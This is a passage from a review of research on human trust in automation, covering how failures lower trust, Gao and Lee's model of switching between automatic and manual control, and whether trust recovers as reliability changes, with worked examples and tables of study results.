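Some asymmetry between failures and successes would be expected even from a person who simply keeps count, although researchers often call the greater weight of failures a negativity bias. Suppose trust were the share of recommendations that had been right so far. For an aid that has been right 80% of the time, one more failure would lower that share four times as much as one more success would raise it. The ratio is 2.3 to 1 at 70% reliability and 9 to 1 at 90%. Averaged over the table, the ratio of losses to gains is about 2.7 to 1, which is lower than the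 4 to 1 that counting alone would produce for an 80% reliable aid.

Counting cannot be the whole explanation, though. If it were, a failure would lower trust by the same amount whether or not the person went on to answer correctly. The balance between gains and losses in trust would also change with reliability, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes. Their groups differed mainly in how often people lost trust.

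#### How the failure rate adds up

A simple example shows why that matters. Let each correct recommendation add 1.5 points of trust and each wrong one take away 4.5.

| Reliability | Right | Wrong | Change in trust over 40 trials | Change if failures cost only 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 4 | +36 | +48 |
| 80% | 32 | 8 | +12 | +36 |
| 70% | 28 | 12 | −12 | +24 |

Replacing one success with one failure lowers trust by 6 points instead of 3, so trust is twice as sensitive to the failure rate as it would be if failures and successes had equal weight. Gains and losses now cancel at 75% reliability. This fits a 2017 experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which trust declined steadily with a 70% reliable system but not with one that was 80% or 90% reliable.

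After 40 trials, trust in the example still rises in a straight line with reliability. If the steps stayed the same size for hundreds of trials, trust would be near its ceiling at reliabilities clearly above 75% and near its floor at those clearly below. An experimenter would see a sharp threshold, even though the operators had no minimum standard and reacted to every failure in the same way.

The steps probably do not stay the same size. Guo and Yang's model assumes that trust stabilises as people keep using the same automation. The example also predicts a gap of 2.4 points for each percentage point of reliability, while the straight line that Yang and colleagues fitted, which allows for each person's general tendency to trust machines, has a slope of only 1.32. If each success instead raises trust by a small fraction of its distance from 100, and each failure lowers it by three times that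 fraction of its current value, average trust settles at 100r/(r + 3(1 − r)), where r is reliability. That is 100 at perfect reliability, 75 at 90%, 57 at 80% and 44 at 70%. This curve is steepest at the top, where an S-curve is flat. The same three-to-one weighting of failures can therefore produce a sharp threshold or none, depending on how the steps shrink.

People's final ratings do not settle the matter either. After the last trial, Yang and colleagues also gave everyone two longer questionnaires, one adapted from Jian, Bisantz and Drury and one from Muir and Moray.

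| Reliability | Rating after trial 40 | Jian questionnaire | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |

On the single rating, trust falls by 8 points as reliability drops from 90% to 80% and by 17 points from 80% to 70%, which looks like the start of a collapse. On both questionnaires, most of the fall happens between 90% and 80%, and trust hardly changes after that. The same 75 people completed all three measures minutes apart. If the groups were of equal size, the bend in the single rating is about as large as its standard error, and the opposite bend in the Muir and Moray questionnaire is about twice its standard error. Researchers who used only one of these measures could have reported a threshold in a different place depending on which one they chose.

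### Which failures cost most

Muir and Moray found in their experiments that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Small unpredictable errors could reduce trust more than large constant ones, which operators can learn to correct. If a pump always delivers 10% more than its target, an operator who wants 100 units can set the target to 91. But if the pump misses by up to 3% in either direction at random, the operator can't correct the error by changing the target.

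This is a problem for any curve that plots trust against reliability alone. If an error of up to 5% counts as acceptable, the first pump is never correct and the second always is, yet operators might trust the first more. The milk-plant experiments also suggest that people become less sensitive to errors as the errors get larger, so most of the loss of trust comes from the first few per cent of error, where an S-curve would be nearly flat.

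It is less certain how strongly the type of error matters. The faults in Lee and Moray's experiment combined random variation with a constant shift, so their equation cannot separate the effects of the two. When Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant, whether a failure occurred and what type it was both had relatively small effects on trust. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) also failed to reproduce Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. They found that dependability, rather than faith, best predicted trust throughout. Unlike the original operators, their undergraduates used the automatic mode more than the manual one. People who leave a pump on automatic get less practice at correcting its errors, which might explain some of the difference.

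A failure seems to damage trust mainly in the part of the system that failed. In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson examined another property of errors, whether they occur on tasks people find easy. People searched for targets with an aid that missed some of them, on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they could have used the help. They apparently reasoned that an aid that misses the obvious must be worse at anything harder. This would be sound for a human colleague, but software can fail at tasks people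 find easy and still do well at ones they find hard.

The memory task allows a rough comparison with Madhavan's result. When the aid and the final answer were both wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person had first chosen the right picture and by 4.2 points if they had not. This difference is in the same direction as Madhavan's, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

It is less clear whether false alarms reduce trust more than misses do. In a second experiment, Madhavan and colleagues varied both trial difficulty and error type, and found that false alarms and misses had similar effects. In the Seattle traffic experiment, trust also did not differ significantly between false warnings and missed congestion. The stronger evidence that false alarms are worse, such as the cockpit experiments of Wickens and Colcombe, is about compliance. A pilot may ignore an alarm that often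 goes off for no reason, but still trust it just as much to catch a real conflict.

Many people expect automation to work almost flawlessly, an assumption psychologists call the perfect automation schema. A single error contradicts this expectation, whereas people expect other people to make mistakes, so the same error should reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person. But in one experiment with human and robot teammates, people were less likely to agree with a human than with a robot after each had made the same obvious error.

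### A malfunction in an automated car

Two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, were a more direct test because they changed what people expected. In the first, 31 people rode along a motorway in a car that could overtake by itself, and played Tetris while it drove. Midway through, the car malfunctioned for about half of them. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each stretch of driving.

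| Group | Before | Just after | One stretch later | End of the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| No malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |

Trust fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction and returned to its earlier level after one more stretch without errors. By the end of the main drive, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Trust also dipped slightly in the group without a malfunction, possibly because the questionnaire was longer at that point, so the malfunction itself probably accounts for closer to half a point of the drop.

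The car also handed control back to the driver twice, as it was designed to do at the limits of its abilities. Trust dipped after the first handover and then recovered. After the second, it fell in both groups and was still falling at the last rating. The second handover came near the end of the drive, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered with more driving.

In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. These participants also experienced a safe stop during practice. When the malfunction came, their trust hardly changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83. Trust among participants who had only heard that a safe mode existed went from 5.60 to 5.13 and then 5.55. Learning about the weakness did not significantly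 lower trust at the start of the drive (5.19 compared with 5.33).

The explanation may have mattered more than the malfunction during practice. Everyone in the first experiment also experienced a malfunction in practice, without being told why it happened, and their trust still fell. But the evidence for any protective effect is weak. The two groups that experienced the malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers tested each group separately and found a significant dip in only one, which doesn't establish that the dips differed.

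### Whether such drops amount to a collapse

These drops are fast, but most of them are small. A wrong recommendation in the memory task lowered trust by about 4 or 5% of the scale, and the car's malfunction lowered it by about a tenth. In Lee and Moray's equation, a 30% fault directly lowers trust by about a quarter of the scale and a 35% fault by about a third, before counting any loss of performance. The tasks and scales are too different for an exact comparison, but a pump fault that disrupts the whole plant seems to lower trust more than an aid that picks the wrong picture. Even after a pump fault, most of the lost trust returns by the next trial if the fault has passed.

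Repeated failures could reduce trust more. Raeth and Reising applied their extended equation to an imaginary combat mission. With two failures, an inexperienced pilot's predicted trust fell to 45% of its maximum and then to 42%. With seven failures, it fell to 42% at first and eventually to 14%. No pilots took part, and the result depends partly on an assumption that trust recovers less fully when danger is high, which Raeth and Reising call a conjecture with partial support from earlier experiments.

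A sharp drop after one failure is also poor evidence for an S-shaped curve, because such a curve would predict hardly any drop. Someone who has seen 25 successes and no failures would estimate the automation's reliability at 96%, using a standard rule for proportions that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After one failure, the estimate would be 93%. On a logistic curve from 0 to 100 with a midpoint of 70% and a steepness of 20, trust would fall by half a point. For trust to fall by 10 points, as it did among the drivers in Ulm, this person would have to lower their estimate from 96% to about 81% after one failure, then raise it most of the way back after a few more minutes without an error.

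## How a loss of trust becomes a switch to manual control

Trust can fall by any amount, but a pump is either on automatic or on manual. Drawing on the experiments in John Lee's thesis, Lee and Moray (1994) found that the choice between the two in the simulated pasteurisation plant depended on operators' trust in the automation minus their self-confidence.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators in these experiments could use three automatic controllers or work by hand, and rated their trust and self-confidence as they went. Lee and Moray then used time-series analysis to predict how much each person would use the automation on each trial. Raeth and Reising give the equation in this form:

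U(t) = φU(t−1) + A₁[T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂B + A₃a(t)

U is the percentage of the work that the operator leaves to the automation, T is trust and SC is self-confidence. B is the operator's general bias for or against automation, a is random variation, and φ and the three As are weights. The first term represents inertia in the operator's behaviour, separate from any inertia in trust.

John Lee reported that a model of this kind accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. Some of that must come from the first term, because someone who stays on automatic for ten trials in a row is easy to predict from the previous trial, whatever their trust. In another experiment with different faults, the model again described how operators used the automation. Their individual biases also matched their general attitudes towards automation, so the bias term seems to measure something real about them.

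The equation is linear, so use should change gradually as trust falls. Raeth and Reising chose weights for an imaginary experienced pilot: 0.10 for past use, 0.80 for trust minus self-confidence and 0.10 for bias. If this pilot has a bias of 50% and their trust in the automation exceeds their self-confidence by 50 points, their use of it settles at 50%. If the difference is 25 points, use settles at about 28%.

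Gao and Lee (2006) report in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that operators of the plant rarely engaged the automation for only part of a trial. They tended towards fully automatic control when their trust was higher than their self-confidence and fully manual control when it was lower. A logistic curve described this pattern better than a straight line.

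Operators seem to switch more readily from automatic to manual control than from manual to automatic. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few switched to automatic, even when staying on manual led to a catastrophic failure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Understanding Is Key* that operators of such plants turned to the automation once they could not cope by hand. Operators may have stayed on manual because they blamed the disturbance for their poor results and kept their self-confidence, in which case trust minus self-confidence would hardly have changed.

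The same comparison may determine whether people rely on an alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, describe a "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", in which people rely on an alarm system if they trust it more than themselves and otherwise do the task by hand. People who rely too little on a good alarm could therefore be overconfident, too distrustful of the alarm, or both.

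Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found support for the idea in newer tasks. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either, which fits the account. Trust and self-confidence were related to use in the same way when people had to detect hostile ships, but there use did differ between the easiest and hardest of four levels.

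Trust alone is a much poorer predictor of behaviour. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and reliance on automation from earlier studies and got 0.15, which means that trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Differences in self-confidence could partly explain the weak correlation.

### Gao and Lee's model of switching

Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, a mathematical theory of choice that Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, people shift their attention between possible outcomes, and each shift adds a little to their preference for one option or the other. They choose an option once their preference for it passes a threshold.

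Gao and Lee give an example in which using the automation is worth −500 if the automation has a fault and +500 if a fault affects manual control. Manual control is worth +200 in the first case and −200 in the second. Someone who gives both faults equal attention values both options at zero. Someone who gives 60% of their attention to automation faults values the automation at −100 and manual control at +40, so their preference drifts towards manual control.

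The original theory covers single decisions, but an operator makes many, and each one affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over between decisions. Their model repeats five steps:

1. The operator updates their perceived capability of the automation, B. If they can see how well it is working, B moves part of the way towards its actual capability, C: B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]/b₁. With a perfectly clear display, b₁ is 1, and less clear displays have higher values. If the operator cannot see how well the automation is working, B drifts back towards its initial value, by a fraction 1/b₀ of the remaining distance each time.
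2. Trust moves part of the way towards perceived capability: T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + random variation. A smaller s means more inertia.
3. Self-confidence changes in the same way, following the operator's belief about their own ability to run the plant by hand.
4. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.
5. An operator on automatic switches to manual only if this preference falls below −θ, and an operator on manual switches to automatic only if it rises above +θ. Otherwise they stay in the same mode.

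The fifth step is what makes behaviour change abruptly. Suppose the automation's capability is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.60. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.15. With b₁ at 2, s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27, which are values that Gao and Lee used, and with no random variation, the model gives:

| Time since the fault | Perceived capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode |
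|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.35 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.15 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Manual |

Trust drops below self-confidence at time 2, but the operator doesn't switch to manual control until time 4. Trust falls by 0.20 at first, but by only 0.10 just before the switch. Someone watching only the controls would see no change until time 4, when the operator takes over completely.

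Because of the threshold, operators whose preference is between −0.27 and +0.27 stay in the mode they are already in, so two operators with the same preference can behave in opposite ways. For example, if both operators' trust equals their self-confidence, one may be fully on automatic and the other fully on manual because of what happened earlier. In decision field theory, the threshold is higher for important, complex or risky decisions, because people think about them for longer.

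#### Comparison with 24 operators

Gao and Lee tested the model on data See had collected from 24 people running a simulated orange juice pasteuriser. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days, always starting on automatic. On each of the second and third days, six normal trials came before ten with faults that grew larger from trial to trial. The faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on the other. Some operators heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard unrelated noise.

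The two kinds of sound and two orders of faults made four conditions. For each condition, Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials. They calculated what percentage used the automation for none, some or all of each trial, and compared the results with those from real operators. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance. Each condition had only about six real operators, so one person's choice could shift the percentage of real operators in a category by 17 points. Gao and Lee also chose some parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the fit does not show how well the model would predict new operators' behavior.

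They then changed one parameter at a time in the condition that had fitted best.

| Change to the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Trust ignores new information (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust matches perceived capability at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly clear display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Very unclear display (b₁ = 100) | 35% |

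Without a threshold, random variation makes the simulated operators switch back and forth within a trial, whereas the real operators spent nearly all or none of each trial on automatic. If the threshold is very high, the simulated operators never change their first choice. Removing the inertia from trust hardly affects the fit, so these data provide little evidence for that part of the model.

The model needs something to keep operators from switching constantly, and a threshold in their preferences is only one possibility. They would also tend to stay in one mode for a whole trial if switching took effort or if they reconsidered only occasionally.

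The model also matched the operators' ratings fairly well, which is a separate check from matching their use of the automation. The correlations with the ratings were between 0.73 and 0.90 for trust and between 0.47 and 0.86 for self-confidence. The lowest correlation, 0.47, came from a condition in which one person's self-confidence fell drastically when a fault began.

### The logistic curve for use of automation

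Each simulated operator switches abruptly, but random variation makes them switch at different times. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the random variation in preference, which is therefore about 0.14 at each update. This is large enough to push some operators past the threshold well before others with the same beliefs. Across many operators, the abrupt switches combine into a smooth curve:

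y = 100/(1 + exp(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

Here x is trust minus self-confidence, and y is the percentage probability of using automatic control.

| Trust minus self-confidence | Probability of using automatic control |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | 11% |
| −0.25 | 31% |
| 0 | 61% |
| +0.25 | 85% |
| +0.50 | 95% |

The midpoint is −0.09, so an operator whose trust equals their self-confidence is more likely than not to use the automation. Gao and Lee gave the simulated operators an initial bias towards automation, so this result is not a finding about people. The curve is fairly gentle. The probability of using the automation rises from 10% to 90% as trust minus self-confidence goes from −0.52 to +0.34, more than two fifths of the full range from −1 to +1.

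The R² of 0.97 that Gao and Lee report for this curve measures how well a logistic curve fits the output of their simulation, not the behaviour of the 24 operators. It is therefore not evidence that real operators follow a logistic curve with a steepness of 5.13.

In the model, the S-shape appears only when the operator has to choose a mode, not in the relationship between trust and reliability. Perceived capability moves towards actual capability, and trust moves towards perceived capability. If the operator can see how the automation is working and nothing changes for long enough, trust therefore settles at the automation's actual capability, apart from random variation. A plot of trust against capability would then be a straight line.

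Two operators can therefore trust the same machine equally at every level of capability but have different reliability thresholds for using it. Once trust has settled, the curve gives an operator with a self-confidence of 0.60 an even chance of using the automation when its capability is 0.51. For an operator with a self-confidence of 0.80, the even chance comes at 0.71. On a plot of use against capability, their midpoints would be 20 points apart.

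Capability is also simpler in the model than in a real plant. Gao and Lee calculated it entirely from the timing and size of the faults, and they acknowledge that a single number is unlikely to describe complex automation well.

### When switching off hides the automation

A switch to manual control can remove the evidence that might have restored the operator's trust. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe at any time from automation they can observe only while using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even if they don't accept its information, but someone who wants to know whether a photocopier's automatic sorter works has to use it.

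In the earlier example, suppose someone repairs the automation just after the operator switches to manual, returning its capability to 0.95. If the operator can still observe the automation, perceived capability recovers quickly, and trust is high enough for a switch back after about five updates. If they can't, perceived capability only drifts towards its initial value, covering 2% of the remaining distance at each update when b₀ is 50, the value Gao and Lee used. Even if the operator had originally believed the automation's capability was 0.95, the switch back would take more than 100 updates without random variation. If they had originally believed it was 0.80, trust could never rise far enough above their self-confidence of 0.60, and they would stay on manual indefinitely.

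Gao and Lee's simulations show the same pattern. The type of automation makes no difference while reliability is falling, because every operator starts in automatic mode and sees the faults. It makes a difference only once the automation is working properly again.

The data from the 24 operators do not test this prediction, because every trial began on automatic. People saw how the automation was working at the start of each trial, and Gao and Lee treated it as always observable. The data do show something similar for manual control, which was observable only when people used it. Operators' self-confidence rose markedly when automation faults led them to work by hand. They had apparently underestimated themselves and could not find that out while the automation was running.

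Gao and Lee's simulation shows that such an underestimate could persist. When the simulated operators started with very little belief in their own ability, the fit fell from 79% to 29%. Starting with very little belief in the automation reduced it only to 75%, because the operators could see the automation working and correct their mistake.

Distrust may also make people watch automation more closely before they switch to manual control. John Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. In Patton's review, people who trusted automation less also tended to watch it more. The average correlation between trust and visual monitoring was −0.31, twice as strong as the one between trust and reliance. An operator who has lost some trust but not yet reached the threshold could therefore leave the automation running and check it more often, and a record of the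 controls alone would not show the extra checking.

### Supervisors who can interrupt a robot

Reliance looks more gradual when a supervisor makes many small decisions. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which people rated both their trust in a robot and their reliance on it. The robot picked objects from grocery shelves in a simulation, and the supervisor could either let it try or interrupt and move its arm with a joystick. The analysis covers 33 people, who each completed 71 trials. On its own, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which had obstacles in the way.

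After each shelf, people rated their trust and their reliance from 0 to 10. A straight line fitted the typical answers: reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27. On this line, reliance rises from 5.2 at a trust of 3 to 9.6 at a trust of 10, with no sign of a sudden switch.

This does not rule out a threshold in each decision. Supervisors either interrupted the robot or didn't, and a rating for a whole shelf averages over several such choices. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted the line to the median reliance rating at each level of trust, which also hides differences between people. They did not ask about self-confidence, so their line and Gao and Lee's curve have different quantities on the horizontal axis. Nobody rated their trust at 0, 1 or 2, where a switch to constant interruption would be most likely.

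The supervisors' actual decisions suggest a different shape, in which the effect of losing trust depends on the risk of failure. Mangalindan and colleagues used these decisions to estimate whether each person's trust was high or low at each moment. With hard objects, supervisors let the robot try 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. With easy objects, they almost always let it try, even when their trust was low (97%).

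Mangalindan and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve to the estimated probability of high trust at each trust rating. The curve had its midpoint at a rating of 2.9, a steepness of 1.18 and a ceiling of 88%. When it is combined with the figures for hard objects, the expected chance that a supervisor lets the robot try is 66% at a trust rating of 3, 85% at 5 and 88% at 10. Most of the change is between 3 and 5, whereas people's own reliance ratings rise steadily up to 10. The two results are not fully comparable because the reliance ratings also cover easy objects, but they show how much the apparent shape can depend on how reliance is measured.

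Interrupting the robot also prevents supervisors from seeing whether it would have succeeded. In the model, seeing the robot succeed with a hard object turned low trust into high trust 64% of the time, while success with an easy object had no effect. But supervisors with low trust interrupted most attempts at hard objects. If they had never interrupted these attempts, each one would have had about a 51% chance of restoring their trust, compared with about 29% at their actual rate of interruption. These figures are rough because the estimates behind them have standard errors of around 0.3 and the model assumes that every interruption counts as a bad experience.

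### Railway signallers

*Understanding Is Key* reports observations of 21 British railway signallers at work, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting, a system that sets routes for trains using the timetable. During each 90-minute observation, an observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

Only one signaller chose not to use the automation. The others left it running and stepped in, usually for a few seconds at a time. Interventions took up 9% of the time on average, ranging from 1% to 19% across signallers. Earlier research had also found that signallers rarely turn the system off completely.

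The signallers' overall trust in the system was neutral, three of them strongly disagreed that they trusted it, and most considered it less competent than themselves. If they had followed the rule from the pasteurisation plant and compared their trust with their self-confidence, many would have worked by hand. But unlike the plant's operators, they could set a route before the automation did, or disable the automation on one section of track and leave it running elsewhere.

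Lower trust went with more of these small interventions. The researchers compared signallers who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day. Trust was higher among the eight who intervened least than among the five who intervened most. Because the groups were small and the researchers tested many questionnaire items, some of the differences could be due to chance. Comparing only two groups also cannot show whether interventions increase steadily as trust falls or jump at some point.

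People in the laboratory may therefore switch entirely between automatic and manual control partly because the controls offer nothing in between. Partial control also weakens the feedback that Gao and Lee describe, since a signaller who overrides one decision can still watch the automation make the next. Signallers sometimes turn the system off completely, generally during extreme disruption, when they strongly doubt that it performs well but also have the most work to do.

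## Whether trust returns when reliability recovers

A single curve of trust against reliability gives one level of trust for each level of reliability, so people would trust automation that has improved from 50% to 80% reliability as much as automation that has declined from 100% to 80%. If they don't, trust is path-dependent, and the curve's midpoint will depend on whether an experimenter raised or lowered reliability to find it.

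In a 1998 study, Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust in traffic information was path-dependent. Low initial reliability reduced trust and reliance even after reliability had improved. Trust also held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. These results are consistent with Muir's theory, which Fox had set out to test, that people begin with blind faith in a system and can rebuild broken trust only with difficulty.

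Recovery from a temporary malfunction is a weaker test of whether trust returns. In the Ulm driving experiments reported in *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), trust returned after the car malfunctioned. But the car worked well before and after the malfunction, so drivers had little reason to change their view of it for long.

### Rising and falling reliability

Heather Neyedli and her colleagues have published three related experiments on changing reliability. The first is *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024). The second, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, added a direct measure of how often people followed the automation. In the third, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

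In each experiment, people recruited online judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, while an automated aid recommended an answer. The colors were split 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. In the second and third experiments, it changed by ten percentage points after every 50 trials. Every ten trials, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

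Both groups experience the same six levels of reliability, so if only current reliability mattered, their average trust over the whole experiment would be equal. Any difference between their averages is the average gap between the falling and rising paths.

Anyone who remembers the earlier blocks should show some gap. For example, a person's trust might equal the percentage of recommendations that have been right so far.

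| Current reliability | Trust when reliability is falling | Trust when reliability is rising |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 75 |
| 90% | 95 | 70 |
| 80% | 90 | 65 |
| 70% | 85 | 60 |
| 60% | 80 | 55 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 |

The gap is 25 points at every level, even though this person gives the first block no special weight. By the last block, the aid has been right 75% of the time overall for both groups, so they trust it equally.

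The real paths looked different. The second and third papers give block averages only in graphs, but their statistical tests show the general shape.

| Experiment | Trust as reliability fell | Trust as reliability rose | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Declined | Declined | Accuracy followed reliability |
| *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* | No significant change | No significant change, similar average | Dependence fell by about 3 points per block in one group and rose by about 2 in the other |
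| *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* | No significant change, higher average | No significant change, lower average | Accuracy followed reliability, more strongly in the falling group |

Trust declined in both groups, which Rittenberg and colleagues had not expected. This decline makes the two paths cross, because the falling group reaches 50% reliability last, when its trust is lowest, and the rising group reaches 100% last. People with more self-confidence changed their trust more as reliability changed.

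#### Dependence without feedback

The second experiment began with 139 people. The researchers excluded those whose own first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 40 in each group. Trust stayed flat in both groups, so there was no sign of path dependence, but there was also no reliability–trust curve that path dependence could have shifted.

People gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Dependence was the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer. Over the experiment, it rose by about 10 percentage points in one group and fell by about 15 in the other. Neither trend was significant alone (p = 0.15 and 0.05), but they differed significantly from each other (p < 0.001). Average dependence was similar in the two groups, so the falling and rising paths were close together here too.

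The ratings may have stayed flat because nobody told people which recommendations were right. Their main clue was how often the aid disagreed with them, which is a weak guide to its reliability. Someone who is right 65% of the time would disagree with a perfect aid on 35% of trials and with one that is right half the time on 50%.

Dependence could have changed while trust did not, even if people never sensed the changes in reliability. People probably switch more readily when they are unsure, and they are probably less sure when they are wrong. In the example, the person is wrong in every disagreement with the perfect aid, but in only 35% of disagreements with the 50% reliable one. They would therefore switch more often with the better aid even if they did not know it was better.

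Accuracy is even weaker evidence that people adjusted, because it rises with the aid's reliability even if their behaviour never changes. If a person is right with probability p on their own, the aid is right with probability r, and the person switches to the aid's answer in a fixed share s of disagreements, their final accuracy is p + s(r − p). With p at 0.65 and s at 0.5, accuracy rises from 57.5% with a 50% reliable aid to 82.5% with a perfect one.

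#### A lasting gap with feedback

In the third experiment, 80 people learned the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than the other group did, and trust did not change significantly across the blocks in either group. According to one sentence in the paper's discussion, trust decreased in both groups, but that sentence seems to refer to the earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues.

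If the gap did last to the end, people whose aid had become no better than chance trusted it more than people whose aid had become perfect. Weighting all trials equally would have produced equal trust, since both groups had seen the same overall reliability by then, and giving recent trials more weight would have put the group whose aid improved ahead. The earliest trials must therefore have counted for more than later ones.

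The published tests have 452 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated each person's six block averages as if they came from different people. This makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. In the worst case, where each person's six averages were identical, the F value of 28.1 would shrink to about 4.7, which would still be significant (p ≈ 0.03). The same treatment makes changes within a person harder to detect, so trust may have changed slightly with reliability without the test detecting it.

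Accuracy changed more steeply with reliability in the group that started with the perfect aid. In the formula above, that slope is s, the share of disagreements in which people follow the aid. This group therefore probably followed the aid more often, which fits its higher trust.

### When different histories lead to the same reliability

Steadily raising reliability for one group and lowering it for another has a drawback for studying path dependence, because the two groups never have the same reliability at the same time. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, some of which avoid this problem. The analysis covers 240 undergraduates who classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that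 its next classification would be correct, which is a measure of perceived capability rather than trust.

In one experiment, the aid was 90% reliable for one group and 60% reliable for the other over the first 40 ships, then 75% reliable for both over the next 80. In another, reliability started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and returned to 90% for the last 80. In a third, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%, and stayed at 75% for a third group.

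People's estimates moved towards the aid's actual reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The aid's most recent performance also strongly affected their estimates. These two findings are in tension, as the first experiment shows. The table gives the expected gap between the two groups' estimates under two simple rules. Under the first, people give all their experience equal weight. Under the second, they start with an estimate of 75% and move it 5% of the way towards each new outcome.

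| Ships since both aids became 75% reliable | Gap if all experience counts equally | Gap if recent experience counts more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 26 points |
| 20 | 20 points | 9 points |
| 80 | 10 points | 0.4 points |

Equal weighting could leave a gap after 80 ships, but it gives the latest outcome almost no influence. The other rule gives recent outcomes more influence, but at this rate the gap should have closed. One model that Strickland and colleagues tested combines an estimate that changes slowly with one that changes quickly. In this model, people use the slow estimate by default and switch to the fast one when a prediction is badly wrong. The slider also started at 50% every time, which could have kept some estimates below the true level.

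These results differ from those of Neyedli's third experiment, even though people in both got feedback after every decision. Estimates of reliability slowly followed the changes, but ratings of trust did not. Perhaps people notice that automation has improved but still don't trust it. An experiment that measured both could test this.

#### Good and bad sessions days apart

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, spread changes in reliability over several days. In three sessions, two days apart, 201 people searched for houses that met a list of requirements. They could ask a recommendation system for help and check its suggestion before submitting it. In each session the system was either always right or always wrong, and eight groups covered every possible sequence. Each session had only two searches, so nobody saw more than six suggestions.

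Trust recovered among people whose system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, rising after each good session. There was also some evidence that order matters, since average trust over the three sessions was higher when the only good session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013).

Inertia alone would produce this result, which Tolmeijer and colleagues take as a sign that first impressions matter. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. After a good session, it moves halfway to 1, and after a bad one, halfway to 0. Over three sessions, one good and two bad, average trust is 0.44 if the good session comes first, 0.40 if it comes second and 0.31 if it comes last. The early good session raises the average more only because its effect carries over into more of the sessions being averaged.

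The last session is more informative because it compares people who got equally good advice after different histories. The table shows how often people in the four groups whose system was right in session three submitted its suggestion after opening it.

| Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3, first search | Session 3, second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84% | 89% |
| Right | Wrong | 71% | 93% |
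| Wrong | Right | 53% | 72% |
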